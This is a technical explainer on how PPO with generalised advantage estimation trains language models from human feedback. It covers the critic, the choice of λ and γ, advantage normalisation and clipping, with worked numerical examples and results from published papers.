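# PPO and generalised advantage estimation in RLHF: what the critic costs and why it becomes unstable when rewards are combined

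## What is being optimised when a language model is trained from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. Training on a large body of text first teaches the model to continue documents, which is not quite the same as doing what a user asks. Developers usually close the gap in three stages. They fine-tune the model on answers that people wrote. They then ask people to compare several answers to the same prompt, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those comparisons. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. It used about 13,000 prompts for the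 written answers, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, which needed no human labels of its own.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the first algorithm to make this last stage work for language models. It uses another network, the critic, to predict how well a half-written answer will score. PPO maximises the reward model's score for an answer minus a penalty for drifting away from the language model's starting point, averaged over prompts and the answers the language model might give to them.

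### Text as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves through a series of states and takes an action in each. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to apply this to language models. The state sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model has produced so far. The action aₜ is the next token. The policy π(aₜ|sₜ) is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. A rollout is one sampled answer together with its rewards.

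When a language model generates text, the next state is the current text plus one more token, so all the randomness comes from the choice of prompt and the sampling of tokens. In robotics, the next state also depends on physics that the designer may not know. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens.

One can also treat the whole answer as a single action. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a bandit environment, meaning that each episode has one prompt, one response and one reward. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, regards both descriptions as valid. Methods without a critic normally give every token in an answer the same credit, whereas PPO computes credit separately for each token and therefore needs the description in which each token is an action.

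### The four networks

PPO training uses four networks and updates two of them. One of these is the policy (also called the actor), which starts as the model fine-tuned on written answers. A frozen copy of that starting model serves as the reference model, and the algorithm measures how far the policy has moved from it.

The reward model has the architecture of a language model, except that its last layer gives one number in place of a probability for each token. For a pair of answers, where people preferred y₁ to y₂, its training loss is

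−log σ( S(x, y₁) − S(x, y₂) ),

where S is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Only differences enter the loss, so the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fixed it by shifting the scores until human-written summaries averaged zero. The reward model then normally stays as it is while the policy trains. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, also tried an "online" variant in which they gathered new comparisons during the run and retrained the reward model 19 times along the way.

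The critic, or value network, is the other network that changes. Given the text so far, it predicts the total reward still to come. Stiennon and colleagues, and later Ouyang and colleagues, started it from the weights of the reward model. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) describes a critic that starts from the same language model as the policy, with a new output that produces a single number. Both the critic and the reward model turn text into a number, but the reward model scores a finished answer, and the score for a given text does not depend on who or what wrote it. The critic predicts how an unfinished answer will turn out, which depends on how the current policy tends to continue, so the correct prediction changes each time the policy changes.

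### The reward for each token

The score arrives once, at the end of the answer. The charge for drift, the KL penalty, applies at every token. Write π₀ for the reference model and

kₜ = log π(aₜ|sₜ) − log π₀(aₜ|sₜ)

for the gap between the two models on the token actually sampled. The reward at step t is then

rₜ = −β kₜ for every token before the last,

r_T = −β k_T + S(x, y) for the last token, T.

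The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. If the policy gives a token probability 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, kₜ is log 2, or about 0.69, and at β = 0.05 the token's reward falls by about 0.035. If the policy instead halves the reference model's probability, the reward rises by the same amount. However, the average of kₜ over the policy's own samples cannot be negative, because it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The KL penalty is named after it.

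Added up over the answer, the token rewards give

R(x, y) = S(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

which is the form in which Ziegler and colleagues wrote the objective. They gave several reasons for the second term. It keeps the policy's choices varied, and it holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores mean something. In their experiments on style it also had to keep the text coherent, because the human judges looked only at style. The penalty has a price of its own. Ouyang and colleagues raised β a hundredfold, to 2.0, in tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, hoping to undo the losses that RLHF had caused on standard language benchmarks; the losses remained, and the reward on held-out prompts fell significantly.

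### Return, value and advantage

The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the rollout:

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T.

Reinforcement learning often multiplies later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ below 1. RLHF for language models generally sets γ = 1. Lambert explains that this is because the goal is to improve the whole answer rather than any one token.

The remaining definitions are averages of the return. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, state them in the standard form. The value V(s) is the average return from state s when the policy continues from there. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return when the next token is a and the policy continues after that. The advantage is the difference,

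A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

or how much better the token a is than what the policy would do on average at that point. The critic is an attempt to learn V.

For example, suppose a policy answers the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" with "The capital is Canberra" or "The capital is Sydney" with equal probability, and the reward model scores these answers 5 and 3. If each word is one token and we ignore the KL penalty, the return is 5 at every word of the first answer and 3 at every word of the second, including the three opening words they share. The value is 4 until the city appears, because both endings are still equally likely. The advantage of "The", "capital" and "is" is therefore zero, while the advantage of "Canberra" is 5 − 4 = 1 and that of "Sydney" is 3 − 4 = −1. The advantages differ between the two answers only at the city name, whereas the raw returns differ at every word.

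### The policy gradient

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters. The aim is to raise the average reward,

J(θ) = Σ π(y|x) R(x, y),

where the sum runs over all possible answers to a prompt. Nobody can compute this sum, as the number of possible answers is astronomical, so the algorithm needs a form of the gradient that it can estimate from samples. The step that provides one is the rule ∇π = π ∇log π, which is just the derivative of a logarithm rearranged. Holding R fixed for the moment,

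∇J(θ) = Σ ∇π(y|x) R(x, y) = Σ π(y|x) R(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) = E[ R(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) ].

The last expression is an average over answers drawn from the policy, and one can estimate it by drawing some. Since log π(y|x) is a sum over tokens, it becomes

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ R(x, y) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ].

Each term ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled token more likely, and the reward determines how far to move along it.

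As it stands the estimate is unbiased but noisy. The remedy rests on the fact that the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, whatever the parameters are. It follows that, for any number b(s) that depends on the state alone,

Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇(1) = 0.

One may therefore subtract b(sₜ), the baseline, from the reward without changing the expected gradient. The condition that b does not depend on the token a is essential, because otherwise b could not come out of the sum. Schulman and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which the baseline may depend on anything sampled before aₜ. The same identity removes from the term for token t every reward that came before t, since those rewards are already settled when the policy picks aₜ. It also disposes of a complication in the derivation above, namely that R contains log π through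 the KL penalty and so is not really fixed: the extra term is −β times the average of ∇log π(y|x), and that average is zero. What remains is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ].

The Australian example shows the baseline's effect on the noise. Let the probability of "Canberra" be σ(θ), where θ is a single parameter, and let θ = 0, so that "Canberra" and "Sydney" are equally likely. Then ∇log π is 0.5 for "Canberra" and −0.5 for "Sydney". One sampled answer gives one estimate of the gradient, which depends on the baseline as follows.

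| Baseline | Estimate if "Canberra" | Estimate if "Sydney" | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | −2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 9 |

The average is the same in every row. With no baseline, a rollout that ends in "Sydney" makes that wrong answer more likely because its score, 3, is positive. Only the larger updates from "Canberra" rollouts correct this in the long run. With a baseline of 4, the true value of the state, both answers move the parameter by the same amount in the right direction. The variance falls to zero here because there are only two answers and they are equally likely. A baseline can lower the variance, but a bad one can raise it, and a baseline of 10 gives a higher variance than none. Using no baseline is also an arbitrary choice, because the zero point of the reward model's scores is arbitrary.

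The simplest baseline is the average reward over the batch. Given the definitions above, the natural baseline is the value V(sₜ), because the weight on each token then estimates its advantage. Schulman and colleagues note that weighting by the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. The true advantage is unknown, so the critic estimates V(sₜ) to help approximate it. If the critic serves only as a baseline, its errors add noise to the gradient but don't bias it. PPO normally also uses the critic in generalised advantage estimation, its formula for computing advantages, which can replace part of the observed return with the critic's predictions. Errors in those predictions may then bias the gradient. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more serious than noise, since an algorithm with a biased gradient can settle on a poor solution however many samples it has.

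### How PPO came into RLHF

PPO is a policy-gradient method that takes several steps on each batch of rollouts while limiting the incentive to move the policy far. It was a general-purpose algorithm before it was applied to human preferences over text. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used it to tune a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They found that 5,000 human comparisons were enough to change the model's writing style, but training on 60,000 comparisons of summaries produced models that mostly copied sentences from the source. Their policy and critic shared one network. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues separated the two so that early updates to the critic would not damage the policy, and found in a direct comparison that separate networks earned more reward. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against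 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on examples. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from summarisation to following general instructions, and their labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Lambert recalls that when ChatGPT appeared, it was common knowledge that it had been trained with a variant of PPO, and many early efforts elsewhere built on the same recipe.

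### Two difficulties with the critic

Stiennon and colleagues made the critic as large as the policy, and acknowledged that a separate network increased the memory needed for training. The critic needs memory for its own gradients because it is trained, whereas the reward model and the reference model only have to produce outputs. Ouyang and colleagues used a critic of 6 billion parameters even for their policy of 175 billion. One reason they gave was that a larger reward model and critic would need more computation. They also reported that the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies in preliminary experiments.

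Their other reason was that reward models with 175 billion parameters trained less stably, which made them less suitable as a starting point for the critic. Zheng and colleagues also describe PPO on language models as unstable and sensitive to its settings, which they attribute partly to sparse rewards. Neither observation isolates the critic as the cause, but there are reasons to suspect it. The critic has to predict, from an unfinished text, a score that comes only at the end, while the policy keeps changing. When developers add several rewards together, such as those for helpfulness, safety and length, its single prediction must cover all of them.

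## How does generalised advantage estimation turn one final score into a signal for every token?

The policy gradient needs an advantage for every token, but the reward model scores only the finished answer. The critic helps by predicting the final score before each token. If the prediction rises after a token, that is evidence that the token helped. Because the critic's predictions can be wrong, generalised advantage estimation (GAE) mixes these changes in prediction with the rewards the answer received. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the mix.

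From here on, V(s) denotes the critic's prediction, which may be wrong, and "true value" means the average return that it should match.

### The residual for one token

The temporal-difference residual compares the predictions before and after a token:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction before the token. The other two terms, the token's reward and the discounted prediction for the rest of the answer, add up to the revised prediction. Nothing follows the last token, so the prediction after it counts as 0, and its residual is the final reward minus the last prediction. Without a KL penalty, every earlier token has a reward of 0. If γ is also 1, each earlier token's residual is just the change in the critic's prediction, as noted in *TPPO* (2026), which proposes a critic trained on how values evolve along an answer.

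If the critic were exactly right, the residual would equal the advantage. In text generation, the current state and the chosen token determine the next state, so rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) would be the action value Q(sₜ, aₜ), and subtracting V(sₜ) would give A(sₜ, aₜ). In the Australian example, a perfect critic's residuals are 0 before the city name and 1 for "Canberra", the same as the advantages worked out earlier. For the simulated robots of Schulman and colleagues, the next state can also depend on chance, so the residual equals the advantage only on average.

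### Adding up the residuals

A real critic makes errors. One way to rely on it less is to use the rewards observed over the next k tokens and the critic's prediction only for what comes after them:

Âₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ).

The hat marks an estimate. When k = 1, the estimate is the residual δₜ. When k is larger, it is the sum δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹δₜ₊ₖ₋₁, because each prediction in between is added once and subtracted once in the sum, so it cancels.

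GAE is a weighted average of these estimates for all k, in which the k-step estimate has weight (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹. The weights add up to 1. The residual δₜ₊ₗ belongs to every estimate with k greater than l, and the weights of those estimates add up to λˡ. The average is therefore

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + … = Σₗ (γλ)ˡ δₜ₊ₗ,

where the sum stops at the last token. It follows that Âₜ = δₜ + γλÂₜ₊₁, so a program can compute all the advantages in one pass from the end of the answer to the beginning, which is how Lambert implements it. The formula is linear in the rewards and the predictions, and developers can therefore also apply it separately to each component of a composite reward.

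At the two ends of the range the formula simplifies:

λ = 0: Âₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

λ = 1: Âₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … − V(sₜ)

With λ = 0, the estimate relies entirely on the critic's next prediction, and the final score directly affects only the last token's estimate. With λ = 1, the later predictions cancel, so the estimate is the observed return minus the predicted value.

### A four-token example

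Suppose a four-token answer receives a score of 1, with γ = 1 and no KL penalty, and the critic predicts 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8 before each token in turn. The residuals are 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

| Token | Prediction before it | Residual (advantage at λ = 0) | Advantage at λ = 0.5 | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
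| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The prediction falls after the second token. At λ = 0 that fall is all that counts, and the advantage of −0.1 makes the token less likely in future. At λ = 0.5 the advantage is −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.2, and at λ = 1 it is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the same token becomes more likely. The sign changes at a λ of about 0.19. The answer, the score and the critic are the same throughout, so the choice of λ alone decides whether training discourages or encourages this token. (Some implementations, including one of Lambert's examples, then subtract the batch average from all advantages, which can change signs again.)

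One rollout isn't enough to tell whether the second token's advantage should be positive or negative. If the second token was a mistake that the third repaired, λ = 1 gives it credit for a recovery it did not cause. But λ = 0 penalises a good choice if the critic's value for the text after the second token was too low.

The last column also has no negative entries. If the score is either 0 or 1 and the predictions lie between them, at λ = 1 every token of a successful answer has a positive advantage and every token of a failed answer has a negative one. The policy can still learn that a token in a successful answer was bad, but only through comparison with other rollouts. With a smaller λ, the critic's predictions can give that token a negative advantage within that answer.

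### When the critic's errors bias the gradient

Suppose the critic's prediction of 0.4 before the second token is correct, but its prediction of 0.3 after that token is wrong. After the second token, the policy actually scores 1 in 60% of rollouts and 0 in the rest, so the token's true advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

λ controls the trade between bias and variance. At λ = 0 the estimate is −0.1 in every rollout that reaches this point, so collecting more rollouts before updating the critic only repeats the same error. At λ = 1 the estimate is 0.6 when the answer succeeds and −0.4 when it fails. The average is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is correct, but the individual estimates have a variance of 0.24.

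A short calculation shows exactly where the bias comes from. Let e(s) be the critic's error, meaning its prediction minus the true value. With γ = 1, the errors add the following amount to Âₜ:

−e(sₜ) + (1 − λ)[ e(sₜ₊₁) + λe(sₜ₊₂) + λ²e(sₜ₊₃) + … ].

The first term depends only on the text before token t, so it acts as a baseline and causes no bias. The terms in the square brackets depend on text that includes token t, so they can bias the gradient. They vanish at λ = 1 because they are multiplied by 1 − λ. In the example, the error after the second token is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. If the later predictions are correct, the average estimate is 0.2 − 0.3(1 − λ), which is 0.05 at λ = 0.5 and 0.185 at λ = 0.95.

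Schulman and colleagues state that the critic introduces bias only if it is inaccurate and λ is below 1.

When λ is below 1, a critic error can cause bias even if it is the same at every token. Suppose the critic's predictions are all 0.5 too high, except after the end of an answer, where the prediction is 0 by definition. The advantage of a token that ends the answer is then off by −0.5. For a token that leads to another 100 tokens, the error is −0.5 × λ¹⁰⁰, or about −0.003 at λ = 0.95. Ending the answer therefore appears about half a point worse than continuing, even if the two are equally good. At λ = 1 both errors are −0.5, so they cancel when the two tokens are compared.

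In robot experiments by Schulman and colleagues, some bias was usually worth accepting. On a cart-pole task, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, the best results came from λ between 0.92 and 0.99, averaged over 21 runs. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99, over nine runs. But for a robot learning to stand up, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. Schulman and colleagues also found that λ = 0 led to too much bias and poor performance.

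### How far back the final score reaches

Lambert gives λ = 0.95 as a common default for language models, which is within the range that worked for the robots. With γ = 1, the final reward has a weight of λⁿ in the advantage of a token n places before the end. For a token 100 places before the end, the weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006.

| λ | 10 tokens before the end | 100 tokens before the end | 1,000 tokens before the end |
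|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A token's own KL penalty does not fade in this way, because it enters that token's residual at full weight. A final score of 5, as for "Canberra", directly adds only about 0.03 to the advantage of a token 100 places earlier, which is slightly less than the KL penalty of 0.035 in the earlier example for a token whose probability had doubled.

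These weights cover only the direct effect of the score. The score also has an indirect effect, because the critic learns from the scores of past rollouts and its predictions then shape the residuals of early tokens. Schulman and colleagues describe GAE as two operations. The first replaces each reward with the residual. This is a form of reward shaping, which redistributes rewards over time without changing the true advantages. With a good critic, a token's effect then appears in its own residual instead of at the end of the answer. The second discounts later residuals by γλ per step, which largely removes those more than about 1/(1 − γλ) steps away, or 20 tokens when γ = 1 and λ = 0.95.

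If the critic is exact, the later residuals average zero whichever token the policy chose, so discounting them removes only noise. If the critic is inaccurate, the residuals also contain corrections to its errors, and discounting removes those too. The robots received a reward at every time step, partly for forward speed, so a window of 20 steps contained evidence of their performance. In the middle of a long answer, the next 20 tokens provide only KL penalties and more of the critic's predictions. The range of λ that worked for the robots is therefore weak evidence for what will work for a language model, especially when its answers run to thousands of tokens.

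The discount factor γ also reduces the weight of distant rewards, but it does so by changing what the critic has to predict. When γ is below 1, rewards more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps after an action count for little, which biases the gradient even if the critic is perfect. Schulman and colleagues therefore treat γ and λ separately, and they found that the best λ was lower than the best γ. RLHF generally uses γ = 1. Lambert suggests that discounting may become useful again for models that act in many distinct steps, such as calls to external tools. But in *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) kept γ at 1 when they trained a model with 122 billion parameters to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, some with more than 300 rounds of tool calls.

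### What the critic learns from

The critic trains by regression. For each token in the batch it makes a prediction, and the training loss is the squared difference between that prediction and a target. The simplest target is the observed return Gₜ. A common alternative adds the advantage to the prediction that the critic made when the policy produced the rollout:

target = V_old(sₜ) + Âₜ.

If GAE uses λ = 1, the two targets are identical. In the four-token example, both are 1 at every token. At λ = 0.5, the second method gives targets of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. At λ = 0, they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.8 and 1, so each prediction moves towards the one after it and only the last moves towards the actual score. These targets vary less from one rollout to another, but they contain the critic's own errors, and the final score may take many updates to affect predictions at the start of a long answer. Schulman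 and colleagues tried both kinds of target and noticed no difference in performance, though again they tested only on robots.

The critic's target and the policy's advantage can use different values of λ. The survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) describes VC-PPO, which trains the critic with λ = 1 and sets the policy's λ separately. A related method, VAPO, adjusts the policy's λ to the length of the answer. *TPPO* varies only the policy's λ in its experiments on λ and leaves the critic's at 1.

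The order of the updates also matters. Schulman and colleagues computed the advantages using the critic from before it trained on the new batch. If they had updated the critic first, it could have fitted the batch so closely that all the residuals became zero, leaving the policy nothing to learn from. Yang and colleagues update the critic first in each step, but avoid this problem by computing the advantages from its earlier predictions.

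### Why many recent runs set γ and λ to 1

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), an open project that uses PPO to teach reasoning to a model without first fine-tuning it on examples, set both parameters to 1, as did Yang and colleagues. *Start Classifying* (2026), a study of critics for reasoning and search tasks, reports that λ = 1 worked best for the policy in its experiments, which used models of 4 to 7 billion parameters and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

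With γ = λ = 1, the final score has the same weight at every token and an inaccurate critic cannot bias the gradient, which may be why this choice suits long answers. Yang and colleagues give another reason, based on how the critic is trained. When the only reward arrives at the last token, as in their runs, every token of a rollout has the same target, so the critic only has to predict the final score from the text so far. A KL penalty inside the reward would make the targets differ again. The drawback of γ = λ = 1 is higher variance, because the advantage of an early token now includes the effects of random sampling at every later one. Some of this noise remains even with a perfect critic, because it cannot predict from an unfinished answer which tokens the policy will sample next.

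The critic is still useful at these settings. With a reward of 0 or 1, its prediction is an estimated probability of success, and the advantage is the outcome minus that probability. A success has an advantage of 0.8 if the critic predicted a 20% chance, but only 0.1 if it predicted 90%. Advantages also differ between tokens in the same answer. Once the policy has completed the difficult step of a problem and the prediction has risen, the remaining tokens of a correct answer have small advantages. Yang and colleagues depended on the critic more than most because they sampled only one attempt at each task in a training step. They had no other attempts at the same task to average, so the critic was their only baseline.

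Explained variance measures how good a baseline the critic is:

explained variance = 1 − Var(Gₜ − V(sₜ)) / Var(Gₜ).

At γ = λ = 1, the advantage is Gₜ − V(sₜ). Even a perfectly accurate critic has an explained variance below 1 when outcomes depend on later sampling. A negative explained variance means that subtracting the critic's prediction makes the advantages more variable than the returns. Yang and colleagues observed this for about half of a run in which the critic had not been trained separately beforehand.

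*Start Classifying* examined the advantages that an ordinary PPO critic produced at λ = 1, using 64 rollouts for each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. The average advantage was −0.597 for failed answers and +0.227 for correct ones. The paper presents this imbalance as a sign that the critic was too optimistic, but an accurate critic can produce a similar one. If the true chance of success is 80%, failures should have an advantage of −0.8 and successes +0.2. Because successes are four times as common, the advantages average to zero.

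A second, more convincing test in the paper compared the critic's predictions with the true chance of success, estimated from 256 continuations of each unfinished answer. The ordinary critic was less accurate than an alternative critic, and the gap was widest where the true chance was below one half, which is where overestimates most enlarge the penalties for failure.

Suppose the true chance of success is 20% and the critic predicts 60%. A failure then has an advantage of −0.6 instead of −0.2, and a success has +0.4 instead of +0.8. The average squared advantage doubles, from 0.16 to 0.32. Since four out of five rollouts fail, most updates push down whichever token the policy sampled, good or bad. The extra push from the critic's error cancels over enough rollouts, as with any baseline, but may not cancel in a single batch. It also cancels only in the plain policy gradient. PPO clips some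 updates according to the sign of the advantage, so an error in the baseline can change which updates are clipped.

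## What does PPO's clipped objective limit, and what does it leave unprotected?

The policy gradient is an average over answers sampled from the current policy, so strictly speaking a batch of rollouts is good for only one update, because the update changes the policy. Sampling a new batch for every update takes a lot of compute, since the policy has to write each answer token by token. PPO therefore takes several gradient steps on each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warn that doing this with the plain policy gradient often causes destructively large updates. Their objective uses a probability ratio to correct for the change in the policy since the batch was sampled, and then clips that ratio.

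### The probability ratio

Write π_old for the policy that produced the batch. It stays fixed while PPO trains on that batch and is then replaced by the updated policy, unlike the reference model π₀, which normally stays the same for the whole run. The probability ratio for a sampled token is

ρₜ = π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ).

A ratio of 1.5 means that the token is now one and a half times as likely as when the policy sampled it. Weighting each advantage by this ratio corrects for the change in the choice of token, because

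Σₐ π_old(a|s) ρ(a) A(s, a) = Σₐ π(a|s) A(s, a).

The gradient of ρₜÂₜ is ρₜÂₜ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ). At the first update the two policies are the same, so ρₜ = 1 and this is the ordinary policy gradient.

The correction is incomplete because it ignores how the policy's chance of reaching the preceding text has changed. If each of 100 tokens has become 5% more likely, the whole passage has become about 130 times more likely, yet each token's ratio is only 1.05. The advantages are also still those of the old policy. The weighted objective is therefore reliable only near π_old, but nothing in it keeps the policy there. When the advantage is positive, ρₜÂₜ keeps growing as the token becomes more likely.

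### The clipped objective and its four cases

PPO maximises

L(θ) = E[ min( ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ ) ],

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Outside it there are four cases.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
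| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Makes the token more likely |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Makes the token less likely |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

The gradient vanishes only when a token's probability ratio has already passed the clipping limit in the direction its advantage favours. In the second and third rows, the ratio has moved the wrong way, which can happen because tokens share parameters, so an update for one token changes the probabilities of others. Taking the minimum keeps the gradient in these rows so that training can undo the move.

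Clipping stops a token's own advantage from pushing its probability past the limit, but updates to other tokens can still move it further. Suppose the policy from the earlier example now answers "Canberra" 20% of the time and "Sydney" 80%, with scores of 5 and 3, and the batch contains them in those proportions. A correct critic predicts 3.4 before the city name, so the advantages at λ = 1 are 1.6 and −0.4. As PPO trains on this batch, "Canberra" reaches 24%, where its ratio is 1.2 and its gradient disappears. The ratio for "Sydney" is still 0.95, so its negative advantage keeps pushing it down until it reaches 64%, a ratio of 0.8. This raises "Canberra" to 36%, a ratio of 1.8.

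If the critic instead predicts 0, the advantages are 5 and 3. "Canberra" again stops receiving a gradient at 24%, but "Sydney" now has a positive advantage and a ratio below 1, so its gradient pushes its probability back up, and "Canberra" settles at 24%. The plain policy gradient would have been the same with either critic, but with clipping, the critic's error cuts the improvement from 16 percentage points to 4.

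### One training step in order

A full PPO step for a language model runs as follows.

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the program stores the log-probability of every token. These are the π_old values.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty.
3. The critic predicts the return before each token.
4. The program computes the advantages with GAE, along with the critic's targets. Both then stay fixed.
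5. It normalises the advantages.
6. It splits the batch into minibatches. For each one it recomputes the token probabilities, forms the ratios and updates the policy with the clipped objective and the critic with the squared error. It may go through the batch more than once before it samples again.

Zheng and colleagues sampled 128 answers and trained on 32 at a time, which gives four updates per pass. Lambert describes one to four updates per batch as common. The code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the policy and critic losses, with a weight of 0.1 on the critic's. Schulman and colleagues needed such a combined loss only when the policy and critic shared parameters. Shu and colleagues describe a stopping rule, found in many implementations, that skips the remaining updates on a batch if the average KL divergence between the current policy and π_old passes a threshold.

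### What normalisation changes

Step 5 subtracts the mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation, over either the whole batch or each minibatch. This makes the size of the policy's updates depend less on the reward's units. It also removes any critic error that shifts every advantage in the batch by the same amount. In the last example, both critics give normalised advantages of 2 for "Canberra" and −0.5 for "Sydney", so both would allow the rise to 36%.

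Normalising advantages across a batch of many prompts removes only the critic's average error. If the critic is 2 points too high on half the tokens and 2 points too low on the other half, subtracting the mean leaves both errors in place. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise. When the policy already does about as well as it can on every prompt in a batch, the advantages may be tiny and mostly random, and normalisation scales them up to match those in an informative batch.

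Zheng and colleagues found that strictly limiting normalised advantages had a similar stabilising effect to limiting rewards, and they recommended limiting rewards.

### Clipping the critic

Some implementations also clip the critic's loss. In the version Lambert gives, the program computes the squared error twice, once for the critic's new prediction and once for that prediction clipped to within ε_v of the old one, and trains on the larger error.

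Suppose the critic predicted 0.3 when the policy produced the rollout, the target is 1, and ε_v = 0.2. Once the new prediction passes 0.5, the clipped prediction stays at 0.5 and has the larger error, so the gradient from this token is zero. If the new prediction instead falls to 0, away from the target, the unclipped prediction has the larger error and the gradient remains.

Value clipping steadies a critic with noisy targets, but it also slows a critic that needs to change a lot. The policy's limit is relative, whereas ε_v is in units of reward, so rescaling the reward or adding another component to it changes how tightly the same ε_v restricts the critic. A limit of 0.2 is loose when rewards are 0 or 1. When scores vary by several points, a prediction that is 2 points off needs about ten batches to recover under that limit if only its own gradient moves it. Zheng and colleagues included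 value clipping in their recommended configuration.

### Unequal limits for the policy

PPO clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which leaves little room for rare tokens to become more likely. With ε = 0.2, a token at 50% can rise to 60% before its gradient disappears, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Lambert points out that this can stop a policy from learning a reasoning step that it seldom takes. One response is to raise only the upper limit. Another, called CISPO, caps the ratio's weight in the update but keeps the gradient for every token.

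*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined which tokens were clipped in a GRPO run with limits of 0.8 and 1.28. GRPO keeps the clipped objective but replaces the critic with a group baseline. In answers with positive advantages, the 50 most frequently clipped tokens included "Wait", "Instead" and "Since", which often mark a turn in an argument, but also "the", "1" and an equals sign. Common tokens have more chances to be clipped, so the list is only weak evidence that clipping mainly affects reasoning.

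The upper limit reduces the variety of a policy's choices and the lower limit increases it, according to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). This is probably because the upper limit keeps some rare tokens rare, while the lower limit keeps others from vanishing. The paper's test used three matched runs of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Removing the upper limit increased the average share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, but its average accuracy per attempt stayed about the same.

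### How often does clipping act?

In the original experiments on simulated robots, clipping greatly improved the average score. Schulman and colleagues tested seven tasks with three runs each, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average was 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with ε = 0.1, and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. The best setting of a KL penalty gave 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because the score on one task was very low.

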